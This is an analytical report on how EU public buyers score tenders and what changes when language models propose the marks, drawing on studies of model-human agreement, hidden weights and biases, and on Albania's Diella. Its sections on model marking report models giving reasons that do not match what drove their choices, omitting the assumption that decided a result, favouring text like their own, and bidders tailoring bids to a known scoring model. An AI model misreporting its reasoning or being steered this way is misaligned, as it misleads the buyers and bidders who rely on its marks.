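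Both formulas keep the nominal weights, but price has an effective weight of 27 per cent under the first and 71 per cent under the second, instead of 50. This is because the price scores span 7.3 points under the first formula and 50 under the second, while the quality scores span 20 under both.

The court's remark about decisive weight suggests that effective weights matter, but a strict test of them would be unworkable because they depend on the bids, and the buyer has to fix its method before it sees those. Almost every tender would fail such a test, and the Finnish drone purchase would fail it by a wide margin. A buyer can breach the condition in *Dimarso* by multiplying scores by the wrong numbers or by marking quality too coarsely to tell the bids apart, but choosing one ordinary price formula over another probably won't breach it.

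The ban on choosing a method after opening the bids helps more, because it stops a buyer from trying several formulas on the real prices. It is less effective if the buyer knows its market, since a city that wanted to keep a cheap, basic supplier could guess before the deadline that the linear formula would favour that supplier.

### Room for the evaluators

The court's main reason was that an evaluation committee needs some leeway in organising how it examines the bids. It added that the buyer must be able to adapt the method to the circumstances of the case. This reasoning is persuasive for written proposals, since a committee can hardly foresee every good idea a bidder might have. It is much less persuasive for price, because a buyer can choose a formula without seeing the bids. A buyer that knows too little about the market to set a fixed scale can still announce a relative formula.

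The answer is also hard to reconcile with the rule on sub-weights. A buyer may not decide late how to divide 25 points if the division could have affected how firms prepared their bids, yet it may withhold a formula that governs 50 points. Lunander's firm, which could offer a basic service or a better one, would have prepared its bid differently if it had known how the buyer would score price.

Keeping the scoring formula secret makes it harder for a firm to manipulate the result with an ally's losing bid, because the firm has to know whether the formula responds to absurdly low or high prices. But secrecy also gives an advantage to a firm with a contact inside the buyer's office, and regular bidders can often guess the formula from earlier tenders.

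In *Achieving a sustainable and just society through public procurement*, Manunza, a professor of procurement law at Utrecht, criticises the EU and Dutch legislatures for not regulating how buyers decide that one bid is better than another. Telgen and Lohmann studied 22 Dutch tenders for temporary staff and showed that price can count for more than quality, whatever the tender documents state. A later master's thesis supervised by Telgen found unintended price preferences in over 60 per cent of Dutch tenders. Some official manuals, including those of the World Bank and the United Nations, require scoring methods that produce such preferences.

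In Manunza's view, scoring formulas can be biased, often without the buyer noticing, and the principles of transparency and equal treatment may fail to prevent this. A formula that favours low prices does not breach equal treatment, because it treats every bidder identically. Publishing the formula would let bidders see the bias but would not remove it. Manunza accepts that buyers need discretion to pursue social and environmental aims, but proposes limiting it through objective standards of review.

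Lehtonen and Virtanen, drawing on decision analysis, similarly criticise the directive for requiring buyers to disclose weights but not the ranges that give those weights meaning. They also point out that buyers need not publish their formulas, so nobody has a full picture of which ones are used in Europe.

Some buyers publish their whole scoring method. Sanchez-Graells's *GC case law round up* describes a tender in which the buyer announced minimum quality scores, a weight of 60 for quality and 40 for price, and a price score calculated by dividing the lowest price by each bid's price. Nothing in *Dimarso* prevents the city from doing the same, and it would take one line in the tender documents.

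### What a losing bidder learns

The buyer must send each losing bidder a summary of its reasons along with the award decision. Under Article 55 of the directive, a bidder whose bid was admissible can also request, in writing, the winner's name and the "characteristics and relative advantages" of the winning bid. The buyer must answer within 15 days, but may withhold information if disclosing it would harm a firm's legitimate commercial interests or fair competition.

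Those 15 days can outlast the minimum wait of ten days before signing, so the first letter matters most. If it only praises B's quality, A can't tell how the city scored price or whether it did so correctly. If the city also gives B's price score of 41.7 points, and A knows both prices, A can recognise the lowest-price formula, since 50 × 10/12 is 41.7. A score of 40 would have pointed to the formula that measures distance from the lowest bid. The points therefore reveal most of what the city was allowed to withhold earlier, but too late for A to adapt its bid.

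The duty to give reasons has limits. In *Evropaïki Dynamiki v Commission* (2012), a dispute over an EU institution's own contract, the European Court of Justice held that the buyer need not explain how it took account of each detail of a losing bid or give the loser a detailed comparison with the winning bid.

Article 84 requires a fuller record, which bidders do not automatically receive. The buyer must write a report that names the winner and explains the choice. For at least three years after the award, it must also keep enough documents to justify its decisions at every stage. These must cover internal deliberations and the preparation of the tender, which should include the discussion that set price at 50 per cent, although the article does not mention weights.

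### What a review body checks

A losing bidder can take its complaint to a national court or a special review board, which can suspend the procedure, annul an unlawful decision or award damages. The EU's General Court, which hears complaints about the EU institutions' own contracts, consistently checks whether the buyer followed the procedure, gave reasons and had the facts right, and whether it made a manifest error of assessment or misused its powers. A manifest error is one that is plain from the evidence, so the court does not intervene merely because it would have given a different mark. National standards vary, but many courts show similar restraint.

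In the bus tender, a review body could easily recalculate the totals, compare the weights with the published ones and ask when the city chose its formula. It would also correct a mark based on a misreading, such as a ten-year warranty that the committee read as five. It would probably not change the choice between a 4 and a 5 for B's quality, even though most of B's lead depends on it.

Judges avoid re-marking bids partly because they lack the evaluators' expertise and partly because the law gives the choice to the buyer. If courts did re-mark bids, every losing bidder would have a reason to sue for a second opinion. The drawback of this restraint is that courts are strictest on the arithmetic, where errors are easiest to find anyway, and most lenient on the quality marks, where evaluators have the most freedom.

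In 2016 the High Court in London examined the scoring of a multi-billion-pound contract to clean up old British nuclear sites. The judge recalculated several marks and found that the losing consortium should have won. The public agency later settled for nearly 100 million pounds. The case depended on reconstructing in detail how evaluators had arrived at individual scores. Few bidders can afford to do this, and it is impossible without good records.

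### The 2026 proposal

The draft regulation that leaked in July 2026 would have required buyers to keep the origin, justification and approval history of their decisions traceable. For scoring, this would show who proposed a weight of 50 for price, why, and who approved it. Article 84 already requires documents that justify decisions, but a record of a decision's origin would also help a review body establish whether the formula existed before the bids were opened.

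The Commission's press release on the proposal it adopted in September, reproduced by Europalov, describes a "comply or explain" rule for the minimum quality weight. Under this rule, a buyer that gives quality less than 30 per cent, or less than 50 per cent in labour-intensive contracts, must explain how it will ensure quality in another way. According to Clifford Chance's *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026), the July draft had required buyers to justify a price-only award in the notice that opens the competition, where bidders can see the explanation before they bid.

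In its *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*, the European Commission promises integrated data collection from planning to the end of the contract, and electronic integrity declarations for high-risk procedures. Neither document mentions a duty to publish the price formula or to trace the origin of a scoring decision. A press summary can leave out a record-keeping rule, so the omission is weak evidence about the traceability requirement. The Commission would have had more reason to announce a duty to publish formulas, because it would reverse *Dimarso*.

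Without such a duty, a buyer can easily meet the minimum quality weight without giving quality that much influence on the scores. In the drone tender, quality and the field test together had a published weight of 50 per cent, which would meet even the higher minimum, but price accounted for three quarters of the differences between the bids. Bidders could discover this in advance only if they knew the formula and the marking scale.

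The proposal would, however, create national and EU-wide collections of procurement data. If buyers had to enter their formulas and marks, researchers could count which methods they use and how often the choice of method changes the winner. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the July draft announces wider publication duties throughout the life of a contract but does not list formulas among them.

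Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act* (2026) describes adoption as unlikely before late 2027. With the proposal's two-year transition, buyers would remain bound by Article 67 and *Dimarso* until about the end of 2029.

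## What changes when a language model gives the marks?

A buyer must normally fix its scoring method before opening the bids. If a language model proposes the marks, that method includes the model, its version and its instructions, and changing any of them can change the winner. The model would also take over marking for quality, the part of the score that courts check least.

### From a bid to a mark

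A prompt is the text a model receives, which in tender scoring is the bid and the marking instructions. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, wrote one for old applications for medical research fellowships. It described each level of three scales from 0 to 4. A research question earned 2 if it was "clear and interesting" and 3 if it was "clear and very interesting". The researchers left out the figures and gave the models only text. A tender system that did the same would leave out the floor plan in a bus manufacturer's bid.

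The same prompt can produce a 4 on one run and a 5 on the next, because a model normally picks its words partly at random. Researchers therefore run it several times and average the scores, so four 4s and one 5 become 4.2. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) ran their main model ten times per application, varying the wording slightly each time. Averaging reduces random variation but doesn't remove errors that recur on every run.

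A model can also compare bids in pairs. Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, did this at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, where scientists apply for time on neutron instruments. Their prompt shows the model two proposals and asks it to summarise them, compare them, give reasons and then name a winner or a tie. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the results into a strength s for each proposal, such that

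probability that i beats j = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

A proposal with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in three comparisons out of four. Ranking 40 proposals takes 780 comparisons, too many for human reviewers. Ding and colleagues paid 0.46 US cents per comparison, so the whole ranking would cost less than 4 dollars. They estimate a single human review costs about 55 dollars.

In a tender, pairwise comparison would be a form of relative scoring, with the same weakness as the relative price formulas, because new bids can change the order of existing ones. Suppose the model prefers bid A to B and C, and B to C, so A has the most wins and comes first. Two more firms then submit nearly identical bids, D and E, which the model prefers to A but not to B or C. A still has two wins, but B now has three and takes the contract, even though the model prefers A to B. This can happen only if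 the model's comparisons are inconsistent, which is likely when bids are close.

### How closely models agree with human markers

Grant applications are the best available stand-in for bids because they too are written proposals that experts mark against published criteria, and funders keep the scores for large numbers of them. A common measure of agreement between two markers is the rank correlation, which is 1 if they put the proposals in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

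Thelwall and colleagues tested six models on 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The best was Gemma 3 27B, a Google model small enough to run inside the funder's secure system. Its average score correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' average and 0.19 with individual reviewers. The reviewers correlated at only 0.24 with each other, so the model was slightly worse than one more reviewer would have been. If the reviewers' average is right, the model would pick the better of two applications 57 to 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

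The model's scores agreed less well with those of the funding panel members. The correlation was 0.14, compared with 0.38 between the panellists themselves. But the panellists had read the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which probably explains part of their agreement. The model also saw only two sections of each application.

Sandström and Thelwall compared language models' scores with expert scores for 142 applications to the Swedish Medical Research Council from 1994. Wennerås and Wold had made this funding round famous in 1997 by showing that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get the same scores. The average correlation between the models' scores and the experts' was 0.22. When two expert panels had scored the same application, the correlation between their scores was 0.62, although this figure comes from only 26 cases.

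The models did about as well with only the title and summary as with the full text. They also had to mark the applicant's competence with personal information removed. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the scores are guesses based on patterns, not evaluations in any meaningful sense. If the same happened in a tender, a firm could spend weeks on a delivery plan that had almost no effect on its mark.

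Results were better at the neutron facility. Over 20 application rounds on three instruments, the correlation between the model's ranking and the human one ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8, and was typically around 0.6. Ding and colleagues used a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and proposals from a narrow field, and either the model or the field could explain the difference. They also checked which proposals led to publications. The two rankings did equally well, but neither clearly separated the productive proposals from the rest, so agreement with experts may be a weak standard.

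In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 research proposals that AI systems had written. The experts' scores correlated at 0.56 with each other, and the three best models' scores correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. The paper treats the models as comparable to the experts, but an average is less noisy than one expert's scores, so it is easier to match. A third expert whose scores correlated at 0.56 with each of the first two would reach 0.56/√((1 + 0.56)/2), or about 0.63, with their average. The models were close to that but below it.

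| Study | Proposals | Model with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thelwall and colleagues | UK grants, individual reviewers | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Thelwall and colleagues | UK grants, individual panellists | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Sandström and Thelwall | Swedish fellowships, average score | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Ding and colleagues | Neutron instruments, combined human ranking | 0.2 to 0.8 | – |
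| *IdeaScientist* | AI-written research proposals, average score | 0.51 to 0.59 | 0.56 |

The low results come from small models that can run offline, and larger ones may do better. But a buyer that must keep bids confidential may, like the British funder, be restricted to models that run offline.

Bids should be easier for a language model to mark than grant applications, because a specification tells it what to look for. But a city choosing one of three bids cannot tolerate some mistakes near the cut-off, as a funder can when it supports the best fifty of several hundred applications.

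Direct tests of language models on bids are hard to find. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) lists tender evaluation as a use for its software tool but tests the tool on academic peer review. *One for All* (2025) had models sort suppliers into four classes, from good to poor, using weights the researchers had set in advance with the analytic hierarchy process. That is closer to a tender, but it tests whether a model can apply a given scheme, not whether it can judge a written proposal.

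The closest test of procurement expertise comes from Poland, where the National Board of Appeal decides disputes over public contracts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took the written exam for membership of the board, and OpenAI's GPT-4o marked their answers using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave higher marks than the human examiners. Their marks were close for style and language but far apart for legal substance. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models.

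### Marks that bunch together

Generous marks don't affect the ranking if every bid gets the same number of extra marks, although they can lift a weak bid over a minimum mark. A bigger problem is that models tend to give all bids similar marks. In one of the British funding calls, the reviewers' scores on a scale of 1 to 6 had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.82, compared with 0.29 for the best model's scores. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) also cites research that found this clustering in model scores.

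When marks cluster, a criterion's effective weight falls. Suppose a model marks the three buses for quality and risk and ranks them as the committee did, but the gaps between its marks are only 35 per cent as large, the ratio of 0.29 to 0.82. B's lead over A shrinks from 12 points to 4.2 on quality and from 2 points to 0.7 on risk. B keeps its 2-point lead on local content, which is scored without the model. A's 8.3-point lead on price now exceeds these three leads combined, so A wins by 1.4 points, even though the city's weights and the rankings on quality and risk have not changed.

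The example may exaggerate the effect, since some of the spread in human scores is noise. A buyer could correct for clustering by stretching the model's marks. It is safer to calculate the correction from old tenders and fix it in advance, since giving the best bid 100 and rescaling the rest would be relative scoring again. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* instead derives each criterion's weight from how well its scores distinguish between documents. A buyer that did this with newly received bids would be setting its weights after the deadline, which the *Lianakis* judgment rules out.

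### Criterion marks or an overall verdict

A buyer can ask the model for a mark on each criterion and use code to apply the published weights. Or the buyer can show the model the complete bids and ask which is best. In the second case the model has to trade price against quality, so it applies its own weights.

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such weights differ. They showed 21 models about 50,000 pairs of answers to the same question. Each model chose the better answer in each pair and compared the two on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. When two models chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9 per cent of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9 per cent when they chose the same winner.

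Much of the disagreement therefore came from how the models weighed the attributes. The researchers estimated each model's weights from its choices. Each model's weights were almost the same whichever half of the data they used, but the average correlation between different models' weights was only about 0.6. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while the older Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. A city that replaced one model with the next version could change how it weighs bids without changing its tender documents.

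The city could try writing the weights into the prompt. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) tested a similar instruction on 1,000 fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The study used regressions to estimate how much weight the court and each of ten models gave to 45 features of a case, then compared each model's weights with the court's on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). Without guidance, the models ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. When the models were told which features were strong, moderate or weak indicators for the court, GPT-5.4-nano rose from −0.21 to about 0.70 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from −0.06 to about 0.63, but two other models that had started near zero did not improve significantly.

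The same instruction worked badly on old German consumer credit decisions. All five models moved towards the bank's weights, but none scored above 0.21, partly because they tended not to adopt its weighting of protected attributes such as sex and foreign-worker status. That tendency is welcome in lending, but in tender scoring it might also lead a model to give too little weight to a lawful preference for European products. The study did not test this.

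*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models choose between two answers when the criteria have no weights. The researchers told six models which answer was better on each of five criteria. The models were to name a winner only if one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Otherwise they had to report that the result was undetermined, and the prompt prohibited guessing weights or counting criteria. All six handled every clear case correctly, but in the 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted, they named a winner between 9 and 81 per cent of the time. Whenever a model made the same choice after the researchers swapped the order of the answers, it had picked the one that was better on more criteria.

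Counting how many criteria each bid wins amounts to weighting the criteria equally. In the bus tender, a model that did this would choose B, which beats A on everything except price, even when the weights of 80, 10, 5 and 5 give A the contract.

Pan and colleagues then tested models that write out intermediate reasoning before answering, and the problem almost disappeared (2 violations in 9,720 judgements). GPT-6.1-sol, a more advanced reasoning model from OpenAI, also followed the rule without error when it had to read the answers itself. But when the prompt did not say how to settle conflicts, it picked a winner in 176 of 400 conflicting cases, and in 119 of those its answer left out the assumption that decided the result. So a capable model can follow a weighting, but its output may not show the buyer that one is missing.

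Researchers at Constructor University in Germany propose that companies choosing suppliers divide the work between a language model, explicit rules and people. According to idw's *Accountable AI* (2026), a university press release, the model organises the evidence and explains the result, the rules do the analysis, and people oversee the key stages.

*Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026), which compared model scores for scientific papers with those of human reviewers, suggests that in some settings a model comes closer to the reviewers' scores if it sets the overall score itself than if it has to add up points. This is plausible, because reviewers don't simply add up points either. But a buyer that has published a weight of 30 per cent for quality must apply it, even if letting the model set the overall score would come closer to its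 staff's instincts.

Cao and colleagues found the opposite for pairs of answers. When they kept each model's attribute comparisons and fitted new weights outside the model, agreement with reference judgements rose from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent. Reweighting with the six most influential attributes worked better than listing those attributes as criteria in the prompt for three of four models, and about equally well for the fourth.

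Applying the weights in code solves only part of the problem. Quality is one criterion in the bus tender, but it covers comfort, accessibility, reliability and more. A model that gives one mark for quality decides how much each of these is worth. If a committee made the same decision after the deadline, a losing bidder could challenge it as an undisclosed sub-weight. Splitting quality into published parts and asking for a separate mark on each leaves the model less to decide, and may also improve the marks. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), models that marked student essays on nine criteria tended to agree better with human assessors when they handled each criterion separately.

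The marks can still be wrong. In the *JudgeProfile* experiment, models that chose different winners agreed on factual accuracy in only 64 per cent of comparisons, against 92 per cent for harmfulness. Checking a bidder's claim about battery life is more like judging factual accuracy.

### Built-in exchange rates

If the model compares whole bids, it implicitly puts a price on quality, which researchers can estimate from its choices. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels with varying prices, star ratings and review scores. For a hotel at 250 dollars a night, the choices implied that one extra point on the ten-point review scale was worth between 68 and 1,071 dollars, depending on the model. Across three versions of the same model, the value ranged from 107 dollars for GPT-5.4 to 500 for GPT-5.4 Nano. On identical tasks, the average price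 of the rooms a model booked ranged from 247 to 393 dollars.

With a similar spread between models, the winner of the bus contract would depend on which model gave the marks. A and B tie when a non-price mark is worth 62,500 euros, so a model whose choices implied 20,000 euros would choose A, and one whose choices implied 320,000 would choose B. Bidders would have no way to know which exchange rate applied.

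The rate is not always stable either. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) also used hotel rooms and found that paraphrasing the question, changing the currency, switching the order or adding context shifted what the models would pay. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues asked models what a person would pay for various items. Someone who would pay 12 dollars for one item and 10 for another should pay 2 dollars to swap the second for the first. The models' answers were not consistent in this way, and Ford and colleagues conclude that no single set of values can faithfully summarise them.

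*EconEvals*, by Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), is more reassuring about consistency. In one of its tests, a model assigns tasks to workers and has to trade efficiency against equality without being told how much weight to give each. The test scores each model on the balance it strikes, how consistently it strikes that balance, and how well it performs when given only one clear goal. Most of the recent models were consistent and competent. In a separate test of patience, 36 versions of the prompt gave much the same result.

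A model can weigh criteria consistently and still be biased. Models that leaned towards equality in the test also showed a greater bias towards the US Democratic Party in two other evaluations. If a city asked such a model to weigh price against working conditions, the model's political leaning could affect who won the contract.

A model can be very good at finding what a buyer wants once the buyer has stated it. In a procurement exercise in the same paper, a model must find the best combination of equipment within a budget, learning from feedback which products work well. At the hardest level, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview averaged 99.6 per cent of the best possible result.

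### Preferences that act as unpublished criteria

Some model preferences have nothing to do with the published criteria, and each would work like a criterion that bidders never saw.

The crudest bias is towards an option's position. In 88 to 100 per cent of tasks, five of the 28 models tested on hotel bookings chose whichever option came first, regardless of price. These were small, older models, but a milder tendency could still decide a close tender. The neutron facility's calculation is based on one comparison per pair, so a preference for the first or second proposal would not cancel out. A buyer can show the model each pair in both orders at little extra cost, or have it mark each bid on its own.

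A preference for known names is harder to see. Eleven of the 23 hotel-booking models that responded to the options favoured all five big chains over comparable independent hotels. After Kireyev controlled for neighbourhood, the number fell to seven. For GPT-5.4, the Wyndham brand still multiplied the odds of a booking by about 3.4. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) varied freelancers' profiles at random and found that reputation on the hiring platform was an important influence on the model's overall score. In a bus tender, a similar preference would favour established manufacturers, whose track record the buyer has already checked at the selection stage. Deleting firm names helps, but a model may still recognise a well-known product from its description.

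In the *JudgeProfile* data, the preferred answer tended to be longer in one collection of reference judgements and shorter in another. A buyer that adjusted its model to match past decisions could therefore bias it towards long or short proposals without noticing. A strict page limit would reduce the effect.

Models can also favour text that resembles their own. *IdeaScientist* measured whether each model gave higher scores to proposals from systems built on its own model family. The bias was negligible for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and larger for Claude-4.8, which is one reason the researchers used Qwen as their main judge. A firm that drafted its bid with the model the buyer uses for scoring could gain marks by chance, or on purpose if it knew which model that was. Once bidders expect a model to read their proposals, some will tailor them to it.

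### Reasons that may not be the real ones

A model can supply fluent reasons for any mark. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested whether such reasons match what drove the choice. They gave models from four families pairs of options, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, adherence and durability, and asked them to choose one and name the attribute that mattered most. They then fitted a simple statistical model to each language model's earlier choices. The statistical model predicted 80 per cent of new choices correctly, but the attribute it identified as decisive matched the one the language model named only 61 per cent of the time.

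The statistical model is an approximation, so some of the mismatch may come from errors in that model. Even so, a buyer that copied a language model's explanation into an award letter could tell A that it had lost on safety when price had decided the award. If code applies the weights, the buyer can calculate each criterion's contribution to the score, but it would still have to check the reasons for each mark against the bid.

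### Cheap to rerun, and more consistent than a committee

Supporters of model marking can point out that human markers are inconsistent too. Two British reviewers who read the same application barely agreed. Ding and colleagues add that a reviewer's mood, fatigue and reading order can affect the scores. Each reviewer at their facility reads at most nine proposals, while a model can compare all of them.

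A buyer can also test a model by having it mark the same bid again with the firm's name removed or the paragraphs reordered, and checking whether the mark changes. Marking three bids on two written criteria ten times each takes 60 runs, which would cost about 28 cents at the neutron facility's rate. Bus bids are much longer than applications for instrument time, but even at a thousand times that rate the total would be under 300 dollars. Asking a committee to mark the bids again would take days of work, and its members would remember their first marks.

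Consistency is less useful if the model is consistently wrong. In a committee of three, two members can outvote a third who dislikes a firm's writing style, but ten runs of one model will tend to repeat the same biases. Using several models helps only partly, because their scores tend to be similar. In the Swedish study, the models' scores had an average correlation of 0.34 with each other and 0.22 with the experts' scores, and the essay-marking models also agreed more with each other than with people. If many cities used the same model, a manufacturer that it scored too low could lose in all of them, whereas the errors of separate committees would partly cancel out.

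Thelwall and colleagues suggest that a model could replace one reviewer at the first stage, or flag proposals that all the human reviewers might have misjudged. The second use would suit a tender, because a surprising mark would carry no points and would only prompt the committee to reread the bid.

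## Where is AI already used to evaluate bids, and under what rules?

Public buyers already use AI for many tasks surrounding bid evaluation, but rarely to score the bids. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania, a Roadmap for Balanced Innovation* (Brojka, 2026) cites a 2025 OECD mapping in which 54 per cent of AI systems in public procurement supported planning and preparation, 31 per cent the tendering stage and 4 per cent later operations. The 31 per cent also covers chatbots that answer suppliers' questions and automatic document checks, so the share that scores bids must be smaller. Among Brojka's examples, Brazil's Alice looks for fraud, a Spanish system warns of potentially corrupt tenders, and Romanian software searches documents, but none of these scores proposals.

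### Diella: from minister to specification

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a virtual assistant called Diella would become minister for public procurement. A note by the law firm Akin, *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), describes the job as assessing each submission independently and objectively. According to MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025), Diella would also award all public contracts, with no human involvement in the bidding process.

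Pérez (2026) explains in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* that the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) first built Diella as a chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Diella's ministerial title changed little in law. Albania's constitution reserves ministerial posts for adult citizens, and the German broadcaster DW reports that Rama holds direct responsibility for the virtual minister.

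More than a year later, there is no sign that Diella has evaluated any tenders, and Rama's own statements suggest that it could not have. At a 2026 press conference, he said that experts had written 450 pages of specifications for a new electronic procurement system, that the World Bank had no objection, and that the state was ready to start building it (Albanian Government transcript). On 17 November 2026 he again said that Albania was ready to start. In that speech, in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar, më shumë transparencë*, he described Diella as still being prepared to evaluate bids.

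The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has given two start dates. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* gives the target as autumn 2027. In October, the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) reported that she had promised a start in autumn 2026. The later date is more plausible, at least for marking bids, because the system for doing so does not exist yet.

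### Who would write Diella's marking rules?

The plan has also become less radical. At an event for the thirtieth anniversary of Albanian public procurement, Rama said that the competent commission would still make the final decision, using information from Diella, according to the Albanian Government's published account. Gazeta Shqip's *“Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni”, kryeministri Rama zbulon rolin* reports that he added in November that losing bidders could check the process by hand, page by page.

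It is less clear who will set the marking scales. A 2024 amendment to Albania's procurement law allows the use of AI. European Movement Albania's *Working Group for Chapter 5* (2026) summarises a June 2026 meeting at which the procurement agency listed bid evaluation among the planned uses, alongside estimating contract values and drafting specifications. Brojka objected that the amendment does not specify the technology, the method or each institution's responsibilities. If the same system drafts the specification and marks the bids, a mistaken idea of what makes a good bus could affect both.

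AKSHI led the working group that settled the terms of reference for the new system. The agency is under investigation over an alleged bid-rigging scheme, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Whether or not the allegation is true, bidders have reason to want to know who writes the system's instructions, because an official who can change a prompt may affect every tender, whereas bribing or pressuring a committee affects only one.

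Brojka also warns that a system trained on past awards could keep favouring firms that won through corruption, and would make their success look legitimate. The risk is greatest if Albania trains Diella on its own procurement records. A general language model that marks each bid against a written scale would have less chance to learn which firms usually win, but would have the other biases of such models.

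The most promising part of Albania's plan is to have Diella collect firms' documents from more than 40 public registries, so that officials could no longer lose a certificate or demand another one. The document checks are pass-or-fail and have a right answer, and a bidder can prove an error by producing the certificate. Albania is also moving tenders out of the ministries and into a central purchasing body, which could reduce corruption without any AI.

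### Committees and software in China, Britain and the United States

In China, electronic procurement platforms compare bid files for signs of collusion, such as rival bids prepared on the same computer. The Tendering and Bidding Law leaves the evaluation to a committee. The committee must have an odd number of members, at least five, and at least two thirds of them must be technical and economic experts. A program can prepare material for the committee, but the members have to apply the criteria in the tender documents and sign the report.

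The US Army has a bot called DORA that gathers records on whether a supplier is responsible enough to receive a contract, but it does not score bids. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reported on 27 October that no federal acquisition rule governed how agencies could use AI in bid evaluations. The FAR Council oversees the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchases.

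The general rules still apply. Under the long-standing text of the regulation, which the government has been overhauling since 2025, an official called the source selection authority chooses the winner. The official may use others' analyses, but the decision must represent the official's "independent judgment". The Government Accountability Office, which hears many complaints from losing bidders, treats ratings as guides to that decision, so the highest score does not automatically win.

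An EU buyer that has published its weights must apply them, and the total determines the winner, so most of the judgement goes into the marks. A US official must also decide whether a better bid is worth its higher price. If the official simply took the top bid from a model's ranking, the decision would be open to challenge even if every mark were right.

In Britain, the Procurement Act 2023 requires buyers to describe how they will assess bids against the award criteria. A buyer that let a model propose marks would struggle to describe its method accurately without mentioning the model. The government's guidance on AI in procurement deals mainly with bidders who use AI to write their proposals.

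| Country | Who sets the weights | Who decides the award | What bidders learn in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | The buyer | The buyer, from the candidates that the committee recommends | The criteria and the evaluation method |
| Britain | The buyer | The buyer | The criteria, their relative importance and how the buyer will assess bids |
| United States (federal) | The agency | The source selection authority | The criteria and their relative importance, but not necessarily the rating method |

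Under all three systems, software that proposed marks would work within a framework people had set. But a committee can accept every proposed mark without changing any entry in the table.

### Is bid evaluation high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the uses listed in its Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes, but not public procurement.

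Brojka suggests that a procurement system could still fall under the heading for essential public and private services. That seems unlikely for a bus tender, because the entry on public services concerns people's eligibility for benefits and services, and a manufacturer that wants to sell buses is not applying for a benefit. Sanchez-Graells (2024), in *Public Procurement of Artificial Intelligence*, classes procurement uses as minimal risk, subject only to voluntary codes of conduct.

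It is less clear whether Annex III applies when a buyer uses AI to score the people a bidder proposes for the work. The annex covers systems that evaluate job candidates, and the EBRD's sample scale for a proposed team requires a similar assessment of people's experience. The buyer is not hiring them, which is a good argument against applying the rule. But when a consultancy will recruit them only if the contract goes ahead, a low score from the buyer's model could prevent them from getting the job.

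A listed system can still be exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects deviations from earlier decisions without replacing human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, which probably includes programs that rate people's experience.

The duties for listed systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Neither date affects a tool that scores only buses and delivery plans. Since February 2025, however, the Act has required organisations that use AI, including public buyers, to make sure their staff understand it well enough.

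Because bid evaluation is not on the high-risk list, bidders also have no right to an explanation under Article 86, which applies when a high-risk system plays a part in a decision that significantly affects someone. A losing bidder has to rely on the reasons that procurement law requires the buyer to give, and the buyer can explain the result without disclosing that a model proposed the marks.

Sanchez-Graells considers this arrangement too weak. A buyer that wants to use a system is a poor judge of its risks, and if it lacks technical staff it will probably rely on the vendor's assessment. Lawsuits over single awards come too late, because by then a faulty tool may have affected many tenders. Sanchez-Graells proposes that an independent authority approve such systems before any buyer uses them. This would help with a fault that affects every tender, such as a preference for well-known brands,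 but less with a prompt that a city writes for one purchase, unless the authority checked every prompt.

### Why data protection law helps few bidders

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Losing a public contract could easily be significant enough, but the right belongs to natural persons, and most bidders are companies.

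An architect or translator who bids as a sole trader could invoke it. Engineers named in a company's bid would have difficulty invoking it, because the award decision is addressed to their employer. A small firm and a sole trader might therefore submit the same proposal and receive the same automated mark but have different rights.

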